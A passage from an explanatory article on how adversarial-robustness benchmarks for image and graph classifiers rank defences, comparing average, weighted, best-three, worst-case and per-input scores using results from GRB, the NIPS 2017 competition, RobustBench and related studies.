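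A crude attack can still do surprisingly well against defended models. Ngo and colleagues tested a simple baseline that uses no gradients or stand-in model and changes links around nodes chosen by their degree and features. They measured how often each attack made a model misclassify a chosen node after a single change to the graph, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. On the citation dataset CiteSeer, when the attack came after training, the baseline fooled an undefended GCN 15.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for PR-BCD, a much more elaborate attack designed for large graphs.

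Against GNNGuard, a defended network, the order reversed, with 4.7% for the baseline and 3.1% for PR-BCD. The standard deviations were 3.7 and 2.1 points, so the baseline was not clearly better, but PR-BCD had lost its large advantage. An average over the two models would put PR-BCD well ahead, while a score based on the more robust model would put the baseline slightly ahead. Unlike GRB's attacks, those tested by Ngo and colleagues targeted individually chosen nodes, but the rankings are calculated the same way.

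### What each score rewards and hides

A defence's average accuracy covers the whole list, including attacks that hardly work and, in GRB's case, no attack at all. It suits someone who expects a mix of opponents like the one in the table, but many small leads can hide one serious failure. GAT ranks above GIN+LN on average accuracy, by 0.81 points, although its weighted accuracy is 1.63 points lower. An attack's average has a similar weakness, because an attacker can improve it by doing more damage to defences that were already failing.

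The best-three score drops the easy opponents and weights the remaining three equally. TAGCN+AT beats GIN+LN on this score, 62.44% to 62.35%, because solid results at the second and third positions make up for its 57.24% under TDGIA. Results from the fourth position down do not count, so the damage speit does to the other nine contest defences does not affect its score.

GRB's weighted accuracy reflects a bad result that the other two scores can obscure, but it can also favour a model that is less accurate in most rows. A model that scored 62.2% in every row, with or without an attack, would have a weighted accuracy of 62.2%, just above GCN+LN's 62.18%. Yet it would be 3.3 to 4.0 points less accurate than GCN+LN in five of the six rows, including the one without an attack. An operator who faces TDGIA every day might accept that exchange, but one who rarely faces any attack would give up more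 than three correct answers in every hundred for a gain of less than two points under TDGIA.

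## Should a defence be judged by its average result or its worst?

Each summary score is the accuracy a defence would have against a particular kind of attacker. If an attacker uses the attack at position i in a defence's sorted list with probability wᵢ, the defence's expected accuracy equals the summary score with those weights. To choose a score is therefore to make an assumption about how attackers pick their attacks. For a list of six results, the assumptions are:

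| Score | How the attacker picks an attack | Chance of using the most damaging one |
|---|---|---:|
| Average accuracy | at random from the whole list | 17% |
| Best-three score | at random from the three that hurt this defence most | 33% |
| GRB's weighted accuracy | usually, but not always, the one that hurts this defence most | 67% |
| Worst-case accuracy | always the one that hurts this defence most | 100% |

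Only the average describes an attacker who chooses attacks without considering the defence. The best-three, weighted and worst-case scores all assume that the attacker can find out what works against the particular model. GRB counts the no-attack row as a sixth result, so its average also assumes that there is no attack one time in six.

The rules in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB) let attackers send the target a limited number of queries. An attacker could use these to try several attacks and keep the best. If the attacker tries k of n attacks, chosen at random, the chance that the most damaging one is among them is k/n. For this chance to match the weight of 0.67 that GRB gives the most damaging of six attacks, the attacker would have to try four. In a table of 145 attacks that weight is still 0.61, so the attacker would have to try about 89. GRB's formula therefore corresponds to an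 attacker who tries more attacks as the table grows.

### The best-three score as an expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is a measure from finance, also known as conditional value at risk. It is the mean of the worst part of a distribution, such as a bank's average loss on its worst 5% of days. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a definition that also works for short lists of results. For a loss L and a worst share α, it is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

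t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)]

where E stands for the average. For a defence, L can be the error rate, which is 100 minus the accuracy. TAGCN+AT's six error rates in the grb-aminer table are 42.76, 36.23, 33.68, 33.66, 33.58 and 32.92. With α = 1/2, the expression is smallest at t = 33.66. Three results exceed that threshold, by 9.10, 2.57 and 0.02 points, so the expected shortfall is

33.66 + 2 × (9.10 + 2.57 + 0.02)/6 ≈ 37.56

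That error rate corresponds to an accuracy of 62.44%, which is TAGCN+AT's best-three score.

For a column of n attacks, the best-three score is the expected shortfall with α = 3/n, so the share of attacks it covers shrinks as the column grows. Three results are half of a six-entry GRB column but only 2% of a column with 145 attacks. Best-three scores from tables of different sizes therefore describe attackers of different skill. Fixing α instead of the number of attacks would avoid this.

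Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, do this for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to control simulated bodies. They ran five agents against 432 versions of one attack. Agent 1 ranked first by both mean and median, although some versions of the attack made it fail badly. Only Agent 5 avoided catastrophic results. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad set of attacks also matters.

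### The NIPS 2017 competition

The clearest published example of average and worst-case results leading to different conclusions is a contest Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the final round drew 107 defences and 156 attacks on image classifiers. Of the attacks, 91 were non-targeted, meaning any wrong label counted as a success, and 65 were targeted, meaning the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label.

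Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran them. Every attack altered the same 5,000 secret images, and every defence then classified all the altered images. An attack could change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps. The organisers chose this limit at random for each batch of 100 images. Attackers could not query the defences.

A defence earned one point for each image it classified correctly. The official score was the share of available points, which is average accuracy over the attacks. The organisers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time. The winner's 691,044 points gave a score of 95.3164%, so there must have been 725,000 points available, or 5,000 for each of 145 attacks. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's worst-case accuracy. They published both figures for seven defences:

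| Official rank | Defence | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

TSAIL won on average accuracy by almost three points, but at least one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Rafael Moraes came 24th but had the highest worst-case accuracy of all 107 defences. The top four would finish in reverse order if ranked by worst-case accuracy.

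TSAIL's defence was a neural network that estimates the noise an attacker has added to an image and subtracts it. The team trained it to restore what a classifier detects in the image, not the exact pixels. The team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), reports that the final entry combined four classifiers, each with its own noise remover, and that the training images came from 14 kinds of attack. Its table of competition results gives average scores and running times but no worst cases.

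Moraes used a much simpler defence. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the paper behind the organisers' baseline, Moraes's program changed each image at random and then passed it to that baseline model, which its developers had trained on altered images made with several other models. The random step raised the baseline's average from 77.3% to 87.2% and its worst case from 1.9% to 53.6%. The running time stayed at about 17 seconds per 100 images, compared with 51 seconds for TSAIL.

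The attack results show the same pattern. An attack's official score was the share of images it caused defences to misclassify, averaged over the 105 defences that had processed every image. Its worst case was its success rate against the defence that resisted it best. A higher figure is better for the attacker in both columns:

| Official rank | Non-targeted attack | Average success (%) | Worst-case success (%) |
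|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2 | 13.6 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7 | 34.1 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4 | 27.2 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9 | 13.5 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6 | 33.2 |
| 44 | Organisers' best baseline (FGSM) | 34.6 | 1.7 |

TSAIL's defence scored half a point higher than Sangxia's on average, but Sangxia's worst-case score was 20 points higher than TSAIL's and the highest in the defence track. TSAIL also won the targeted attack track, where its attack produced the chosen wrong label 40.2% of the time. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero.

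### The case for the average

The average uses all the data. TSAIL's average accuracy is based on 725,000 classifications, while its worst case is based on 5,000. The worst case can also hide large differences between defences. In the targeted track, ranking by worst case would have tied all the entries at zero, even though TSAIL's average accuracy was 40.2%, more than twice the 20.0% of the organisers' best baseline.

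One odd attack also has little effect on an average. Without its worst result, 11.8%, TSAIL's average over the other 144 attacks would have been 95.9% instead of 95.3%. If that attack had exploited a bug that the team could fix in an afternoon, 11.8% would poorly describe the whole defence.

The drawback of this stability is that an attack that defeats the defence almost completely lowers its score by only 0.6 points. Very low results were also too common to dismiss as accidents. All of the top five had a worst case below 30%, and each of the 107 defences misclassified at least 46% of the images under at least one attack.

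A better argument for the average is that many real attackers are unselective. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, argues that most people can't be facing the traditional attacker of security textbooks, who keeps trying attacks on one victim until something works. Even if there were two million attackers, the internet's two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

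Criminals who want money also need their average gain to exceed their average cost. This favours attacks that cost little more to send to a million people than to a thousand, such as mass phishing emails. Tailoring an attack takes effort for every target, and most targets are unprofitable. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

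*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Attackers like these send the same attacks to every company, regardless of the defence it has installed. A defence's expected accuracy is therefore its average over those attacks, and its worst result would be too pessimistic an estimate.

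However, this supports an average weighted by how often each attack occurs, not necessarily the plain average. Criminals who send one attack to everyone will prefer one that works on many people, so some attacks will be far more common than others. With equal weights, the average depends on which attacks were submitted to the contest. About two-fifths of them were targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than the non-targeted ones. Some of TSAIL's 95.3% therefore comes from withstanding attacks that a criminal would have little reason to use. An operator with records of past attacks could replace the equal weights with observed frequencies.

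### The case for the worst result

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is truly effective only if no attack gets past it. On this view, 144 good results do not compensate for one bad one, since an attacker who knows which attack caused the bad result will use it every time. Against such an attacker, TSAIL would classify 11.8% of images correctly and Moraes at least 53.6%.

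The worst case can matter even without an opponent. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but someone trying to make the system fail might find it. The researchers suggest that this kind of worst-case evaluation makes sense for a self-driving car's vision system, while a spam filter facing an outsider needs a very different one.

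The competition's own baseline shows how attackers respond when they learn more about a defence. It came first of 70 entries in the first development round, averaging 95.3%, close to its 97.9% on unaltered images. Its developers then released the model, so entrants could build attacks specifically against it. In the final round it averaged 77.3%, with a worst case of 1.9%. The release may not explain the whole fall, because the final round also used different images and entrants had had two more months to improve their attacks. But anyone who had chosen the model for its first-round average would have badly overestimated its later accuracy.

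Andam and colleagues found further evidence that attackers gain by fitting the attack to the defence. For each of six defended agents, they identified the strongest 5% of their 432 attack versions, and the six lists had little in common. A fixed mixture of attacks cannot represent an opponent who tunes the attack to each defence, but a minimum uses each defence's own worst result.

One objection to judging a defence by its worst result is that attackers may not know which attack will work best. Under the competition's rules, nobody attacking TSAIL could have known which of the 145 attacks would reduce its accuracy to 11.8%. But attackers often get more chances against a deployed system. A spammer can send a message, see whether it arrives and try again. Carlini and colleagues also advise assuming that attackers know how a defence works, since designs rarely stay secret. The objection is strongest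 where each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or where attackers never learn whether they succeeded.

The minimum also ignores every result except the worst. A defence that scored 7% under every attack would rank above Stanford & Suns, whose worst case was 6.8% but whose average was 91.1%. That ranking is correct against an opponent who always finds the best attack, but Stanford & Suns is much better if the opponent sometimes fails to find it. Ranking by the minimum therefore makes sense only if we are nearly certain that the attacker will find the best attack, at least when the worst cases are close.

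The lowest result in a table may also be too optimistic. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that results against a fixed attacker matter only to the extent that this attacker would find the failures that exist. A stronger attack may be missing from the table. An opponent might also choose a different attack for each image, and Goodfellow notes in *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) that this can do far more damage than any single attack in the list. Moraes's defence could therefore do worse than its lowest result of 53.6%, but TSAIL's lowest result of 11.8% already proves that its defence has a serious weakness.

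### The case for a score in between

Most attackers probably take some account of the defence but may not find its weakest point. A score between the average and the worst result allows for this by penalising very low accuracy under one attack while still giving credit for the other results. It would therefore put Stanford & Suns well above the imaginary defence that scores 7% against every attack.

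The scores differ in how much they count results other than the worst three. With 145 attacks, the best-three score discards the other 142 results. GRB's weighted accuracy uses every result, as claimed, but most have too little effect to notice. The three worst carry 83% of the weight, the other 142 share 17%, and the best counts for about 0.003%.

Although the organisers published only two figures for each defence, these are enough to show which of TSAIL and Moraes would win under GRB's weights. Moraes never scored below 53.6%, so no weighted average of his results can be lower than that. TSAIL's worst result has a weight of 0.61, and its other results average 95.9%. Since the weights favour the lower results, the other 144 can't add more than they would if they were all equal to that average. TSAIL's weighted accuracy is therefore at most

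0.61 × 11.8 + 0.39 × 95.9 ≈ 44.6%

Moraes would win by at least nine points. The published figures don't show which defence would rank higher on the best-three measure. If Moraes's three worst results were all about 53.6%, TSAIL would need to average more than 74.5% on its second- and third-worst results to beat him. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* says that TSAIL fell as low as 11.8% on "some attacks", which suggests that more than one attack greatly reduced its accuracy, but the paper gives no further results.

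Critics of intermediate scores usually object that somebody has to choose the weights, and Andam and colleagues' results show that this choice can decide which defence wins. They compared their own method, Advis, with an older one, SA-Reg, on a simulated two-legged walker, among other tasks. On the walker, Advis did better when they counted only the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and SA-Reg did better when they counted more. Without an attack, SA-Reg earned a reward of 6,129 and Advis 4,627. Under the most damaging attack on each, SA-Reg fell to 401 and Advis to 2,155, though results varied greatly between runs.

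But the plain average and the minimum involve a choice of weights too, and an extreme one. It is more useful to ask how large the chance of a well-chosen attack must be before the preferred defence changes. Suppose an attacker finds the most damaging of the 145 attacks with probability q and otherwise picks one at random. The expected accuracies, in per cent, are:

- TSAIL: 95.3 − 83.5q
- Moraes: 87.2 − 33.6q

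The two are equal when q is about 0.16. TSAIL is the better choice if attackers find its weak point less than about one time in six, and Moraes is better if they find it more often. None of the other five defences in the table comes first at any value of q. An operator can use this result with only a rough estimate of q. It is probably well above 0.16 for a service that lets anyone submit images repeatedly and see the labels, but may be close to zero for one that attackers reach only through untargeted mass mailings.

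The same calculation for the attacks gives a much lower threshold. Choosing Sangxia's program over TSAIL's lowers an attacker's average success by only half a point. Sangxia's is the better choice if the program has more than about a 2% chance of meeting its most resistant defence, with the target otherwise drawn at random from the 105 defences.

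## What should each score in the table measure?

A summary score depends on what each cell in the table measures. Each cell in GRB's table gives a defence's accuracy on a whole test set, as a plain percentage, at one attack strength. Other benchmarks let the attacker choose a different attack for each input, divide a defence's accuracy by the best accuracy any model could achieve, or test many attack strengths. Each of these choices can change how the defences rank, even if the scores are summarised in the same way.

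### One attack for the whole test set, or the best attack for each input?

Worst-case accuracy measures how well a model does when the attacker picks one attack and uses it on every item. In the per-input worst case, the attacker can pick a different attack for each item, so an item counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it.

Let c(a, i) be 1 if the model classifies item i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. With N items, the two scores are:

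- Worst-case accuracy = the minimum over attacks a of (1/N) × Σᵢ c(a, i)
- Per-input worst case = (1/N) × Σᵢ (the minimum over attacks a of c(a, i))

The second score, the average of each item's minimum result over all attacks, can never exceed the first, the accuracy under the strongest single attack. On each item, the minimum is no higher than the result under that attack.

The gap can be large. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images:

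| | Attack 1 (%) | Attack 2 (%) | Average (%) | Worst case (%) | Per-input worst case (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The attacks fool the model on different halves | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The attacks fool the model on the same half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first four figures are the same in both rows, so no calculation on an attack-versus-defence table can distinguish the two situations. The per-input score requires the result for every item.

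Goodfellow extends this example to n attacks and n images, where each attack fools the model on a different image. With 145 of each, the model's accuracy would be 99.3% under every attack, so the average and worst-case accuracy would also be 99.3%, but the per-input score would be zero.

Carlini and colleagues recommend per-input reporting, although they note that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure. They also favour it because it settles comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and the other against attack Y.

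Whether the per-input score is realistic depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker with a copy of the model can try every attack on the copy and send only the one that works. Goodfellow lists cases where this fails: the service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting, the attacker may see the input too late to try many attacks, or the model may behave randomly, so that an input that fooled it once does not fool it again.

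For graph injection attacks in GRB, accuracy under a single attack is closer than a per-input score to what an attacker could achieve. An attacker can alter each image separately, but in GRB must use one set of injected nodes against all the target nodes at once. A per-input score would combine the damage from several sets of injected nodes, each within the limit on its own but exceeding it if used together.

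### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is the most widely used per-input test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning for each new model:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to make the model less confident in the right class.
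- Targeted APGD works in a similar way but pushes the image towards each of nine likely wrong classes, using a different measure of error.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Square makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein chose attacks that work differently because a defence that isn't robust can still make one kind fail. On one model, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as with no attack, while Square reduced it to 20.44%.

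Of 49 models whose answers involve no randomness, all but one had a lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their own papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

Their results also show how much the per-input rule matters. The three models below all use forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

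| | Adversarial interpolation | Feature scattering | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APGD-CE | 71.40 | 64.42 | 44.75 |
| Targeted APGD | 37.54 | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| Targeted FAB | 38.99 | 38.48 | 44.75 |
| Square | 66.88 | 59.12 | 53.10 |
| Average accuracy | 53.70 | 49.83 | 46.72 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 37.54 | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| Per-input worst case | 36.45 | 36.64 | 44.04 |

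The per-input order is the reverse of the order by average accuracy. Most of the change comes from replacing the average with a minimum, which moves standard adversarial training from last to first. Choosing the attack separately for each image then swaps the other two, whose scores differ by at most 0.3 points on both measures.

This pattern is typical of the 25 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at this strength. The per-input score was within 0.3 points of the worst-case accuracy for 19 of them, and the largest gap was 2.17 points. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks between the two scores. These results support Carlini and colleagues' remark that the two scores are often close, but they come from only four attacks, two of which are versions of the same method.

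*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. To save time, AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that survived the earlier ones. This doesn't affect the final score, but a normal run produces no separate accuracy for each attack.

The leaderboard excludes models that behave randomly, have zero gradients, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks tend to make them look more robust than they are. It also has a column for "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure whenever another test has reduced accuracy further.

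In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench was a large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021. The second entry takes this same network and adds MeanSparse, a step that filters the network's internal signals:

| | AutoAttack (%) | Best known (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leading network | 73.71 | 73.71 |
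| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |

MeanSparse appears to add 1.57 points under AutoAttack alone, but the modified network scores 0.61 points below the original under a version of APGD that works around the added step. The same thing happens on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where MeanSparse raises the leading network's AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but its best known accuracy is 42.25%.

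The CIFAR-10 entry in 16th place received a larger correction. It would be fifth on AutoAttack alone, but its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added images made to fool the older model it is based on. Even a per-input score is therefore only an upper bound on robustness.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The successor to the NIPS 2017 competition, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), also chose the strongest attack for each image, but it measured the size of the change instead of accuracy. Attackers had to find the smallest change that would make the model wrong. They could send the model up to 1,000 test inputs for each image and see its answers, which the 2017 rules had not allowed.

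The organisers calculated a model's score in two steps:

1. For each image, they took the smallest successful change found by any of the five leading attacks.
2. They took the median of these sizes over all the images.

A higher score is better for the model, since it means that the attackers needed larger changes. Here is a small invented example with two attacks and five images:

| Image | Change needed by attack 1 | Change needed by attack 2 | Smaller of the two |
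|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Median | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The model scores 4, although its median would be 6 against the first attack alone and 7 against the second.

The score needs no fixed limit on the size of a change, and the organisers chose the median to keep a few extreme images from dominating it. Such extremes could arise when an attack failed on an image, because the organisers then recorded the distance from that image to a plain grey one (AIcrowd, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*, 2018). But the median ignores how easily the model is fooled on its weakest images. In the example, almost invisible changes to images 1 and 2 could fool the model, and it would still score 4.

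An attack's score was the median change it needed across all the images and the five leading models, and lower was better. The models' ranking also depended on the five leading attacks, so each top-five list affected the other.

Such lists may never stop changing. Suppose each list has only one place. Attack 1 needs a change of 4 on model 1 and 2 on model 2, while attack 2 needs 2 on model 1 and 4 on model 2. If attack 1 is on the list, model 1 leads. Attack 2 is better against model 1, so it replaces attack 1, and model 2 then leads. Attack 1 is better against model 2, so it returns to the list and the cycle repeats.

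The organisers avoided an endless cycle by keeping both lists fixed between evaluation rounds. In each round, they tested every model against every attack on 10 images and kept the better half of each, then repeated this with 20 images, and so on until ten models and ten attacks remained. They tested these against each other on the full set of 200 images to choose the top five. The final round worked the same way but ended with 500 secret images.

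Brendel and colleagues conclude that the circularity doesn't affect the final result, because every model is tested against every attack. The first stage does test every model against every attack, but on only 10 images, so a good entry could still be eliminated early through bad luck.

### Accuracy, or accuracy relative to the best achievable?

Some attacks are so strong that no known model does well against them. A plain minimum then mostly measures how each defence copes with the hardest attack, and a per-input score can never be higher than the accuracy under that attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, try to correct for this with a competitiveness ratio:

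competitiveness ratio = 100 × (the defence's accuracy under an attack) / (the best achievable accuracy under that attack)

A ratio of 100 means the defence does as well as a model built for that one attack. Dai and colleagues summarise the ratios by their average and their minimum over all attacks.

Dividing in this way gives hard attacks more influence. Suppose that the best achievable accuracy is 80% under an easy attack and 20% under a hard one:

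| | Best achievable (%) | Defence A (%) | Defence B (%) | A's ratio | B's ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy attack | 80 | 76 | 64 | 95 | 80 |
| Hard attack | 20 | 8 | 16 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | | 42 | 40 | 67.5 | 80 |

Defence A has a higher average accuracy than B but a lower average ratio. One point of accuracy adds 100/80 = 1.25 points to the ratio under the easy attack and 100/20 = 5 points under the hard one, so the hard attack counts four times as much. If the best achievable accuracy under the hard attack were 5%, that attack would count 16 times as much.

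When the denominator is small, errors in estimating it also change the ratio more. Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimated it by training three modest-sized ResNet-18 models directly against each attack and averaging their results. If the true best is 5% and the estimate is 4%, a defence with 2% accuracy gets a ratio of 50 instead of 40. A larger network can also beat the ResNet-18 models and so get a ratio above 100.

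Their study tests 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, including limited changes to colour values, shifts in colour, and distortions that move pixels around. They ran each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks, and added a case with no attack, much as GRB does.

The highest average ratio was 67.76, from a model trained on three types of attack with extra data. The highest worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Since the best achievable accuracy can't exceed 100%, even the defence with that ratio was at most 3.3% accurate under some attack, while random guessing among ten classes would be about 10% accurate. The three defences with the highest worst-case ratios ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio.

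Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to defend against. Under the elastic attack, one of these, no defence had an average ratio above 38.48. The two summaries also conflicted when Dai and colleagues trained models for longer, as the average ratio generally rose while the worst-case ratio fell.

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues divide each defence's lowest accuracy by the lowest best-achievable accuracy. That denominator is the same for every defence, so this ranks the defences by worst-case accuracy. Dividing attack by attack puts the same three defences on top but reverses their order. For averages, the equivalent calculation leaves the top three unchanged. The reversal matters less than it might seem, because the three worst-case ratios are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, which all represent near-total failure.

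In GRB's grb-aminer table, dividing by the highest accuracy in each row would make almost no difference, because it would scale every row by nearly the same amount. Among the four models excerpted earlier, that accuracy is always between 67.69% and 68.04%. Whether to divide matters when attacks differ greatly in difficulty, as they do when a benchmark includes each attack at 20 strengths.

A relative score suits a researcher who wants to know where a better defence is possible, but it is less useful to an operator, who has to deal with the model's wrong answers. In the invented example, B's ratio of 80 under the hard attack is impressive for a defence, but the model is still wrong 84% of the time.

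### One strength of attack, or many?

A model's accuracy falls as the attacker makes larger changes, so its robustness is a curve of accuracy against the size of the change. RobustBench reports one point on that curve for each of its tests, such as accuracy at a maximum change of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It takes these limits from earlier research, which set them low enough that the right answer should stay the same.

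*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically high, because AutoAttack then alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. In *ROBIC* (2021), Maho, Bonnet and colleagues object to any arbitrary limit. They propose the half-distortion, the size of change that halves a model's accuracy.

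Maho and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the change grows. If A is the accuracy without an attack and h is the half-distortion, the accuracy at a change of size D is about

A × 2^(−D/h)

This formula shows why testing at a single attack strength can mislead. Maho and colleagues measured the change as a typical difference in colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. EfficientNet AdvProp, an image classifier, had 84.3% accuracy and a half-distortion of 0.31 when the attacker knew the model fully. An adversarially trained ResNet50 had 60.8% accuracy but a half-distortion of 2.56. By the formula, the two curves cross at a change of about 0.17. EfficientNet is more accurate below that size and ResNet50 above it, so their ranking depends on the limit a benchmark uses.

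The most recent alternative uses the whole curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define a Defense Optimality Index, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Run a set of attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that fools the defence.
2. Plot the share of images that survive changes of each size, and measure the area under this curve.
3. Imagine an ideal combination that uses, for each image, whichever defence in the pool requires the largest change, and measure the area under its curve.
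4. Divide the first area by the second.

The first step makes this a per-input score, because a different attack can be the strongest on each image. The area under the curve is the average size of the smallest successful changes. With N images, an image whose smallest successful change has size d adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 to d, and therefore d/N to the area. The index thus resembles the Adversarial Vision Challenge's score, but it uses the mean instead of the median and divides by the ideal combination.

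Here is an invented pool of two defences and three images, with the smallest successful change for each:

| | Defence A | Defence B | Ideal combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Image 3 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 6.33 |
| Index (%) | 79 | 63 | 100 |

A has the higher index because of its strong result on the third image. But if the attacker can only make changes up to size 3, A gets one of the three images right and B gets all three.

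The ideal combination affects the defences' scores but not their order. Every defence in the pool has the same denominator, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by the average smallest change. A strong new defence could lower every other defence's index without changing their order. The denominator in MultiRobustBench's ratio can affect the order because it varies from attack to attack.

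### How do rankings at a single strength compare with the index?

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, using 1,000 images for each test. They measured the size of a change to an image in four ways, two of which RobustBench also uses. ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it reflects the change to the whole image.

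When the CIFAR-10 defences were ranked with AutoAttack at ten different ℓ2 strengths, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

Those shifts cover a wide range of strengths. A narrower comparison is between the index and the ranking at the standard strength alone, using the same set of attacks for both. The table shows some of the models that move, under the paper's labels:

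| Test | Model | Accuracy at standard strength (%) | Rank at standard strength | Rank by index |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | C8 | 62.2 | 14 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | C9 | 58.9 | 15 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | C20 | 68.2 | 7 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | C6 | 66.7 | 3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | C4 | 67.9 | 1 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | I3 | 54.1 | 1 | 4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | I9 | 54.0 | 2 | 1 |

The size of the disagreement depends on the test. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.80, and C8 and C9 account for most of the difference. C8 was trained to resist changes with a limited total (ℓ1), and C9 was trained on three kinds of change at once. Both are mediocre at the standard ℓ2 strength but resist larger changes better than their rivals do.

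Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the correlation is about 0.99 and no model moves more than two places, although the leader changes. On ImageNet, I3 leads I9 by only one image out of 1,000 at the standard strength, so I3's fall to fourth reflects how close that ranking was as much as it reflects the index.

The index removes the need to choose an attack strength, but the ranking still depends on how changes are measured. C6 is first under ℓ∞ and 16th of 20 under ℓ2. The index also counts robustness to very large changes, up to the size at which every defence fails on every image. Anyone who agrees that 8/255 is already too easy to detect would see little value in resisting still larger changes.

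Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use. Sometimes this choice does not affect the comparison. Under ℓ∞, C9's curve lies below C6's at every size of change, even though the set of attacks run against C9 used only a third as much computation. More computation can only lower C9's curve, so a practitioner could reject C9 in favour of C6 without running the full test or choosing a strength.

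## What happens when attacks are added, removed or duplicated?

A benchmark's organisers also affect its ranking by choosing which attacks to include, because that choice implicitly sets the weights. A plain average gives every listed attack the same weight, so an attack that appears twice under different names counts twice.

Partial overlap has a similar effect. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) examines ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs degraded in ways such as blurring or changed brightness. Some corruptions overlap with the rest more than others do, so a network's overall score follows its robustness to blurs more closely than its robustness to brightness changes. Overlap can therefore weight the score without anyone choosing the weights.

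### The near-duplicates in GRB's table

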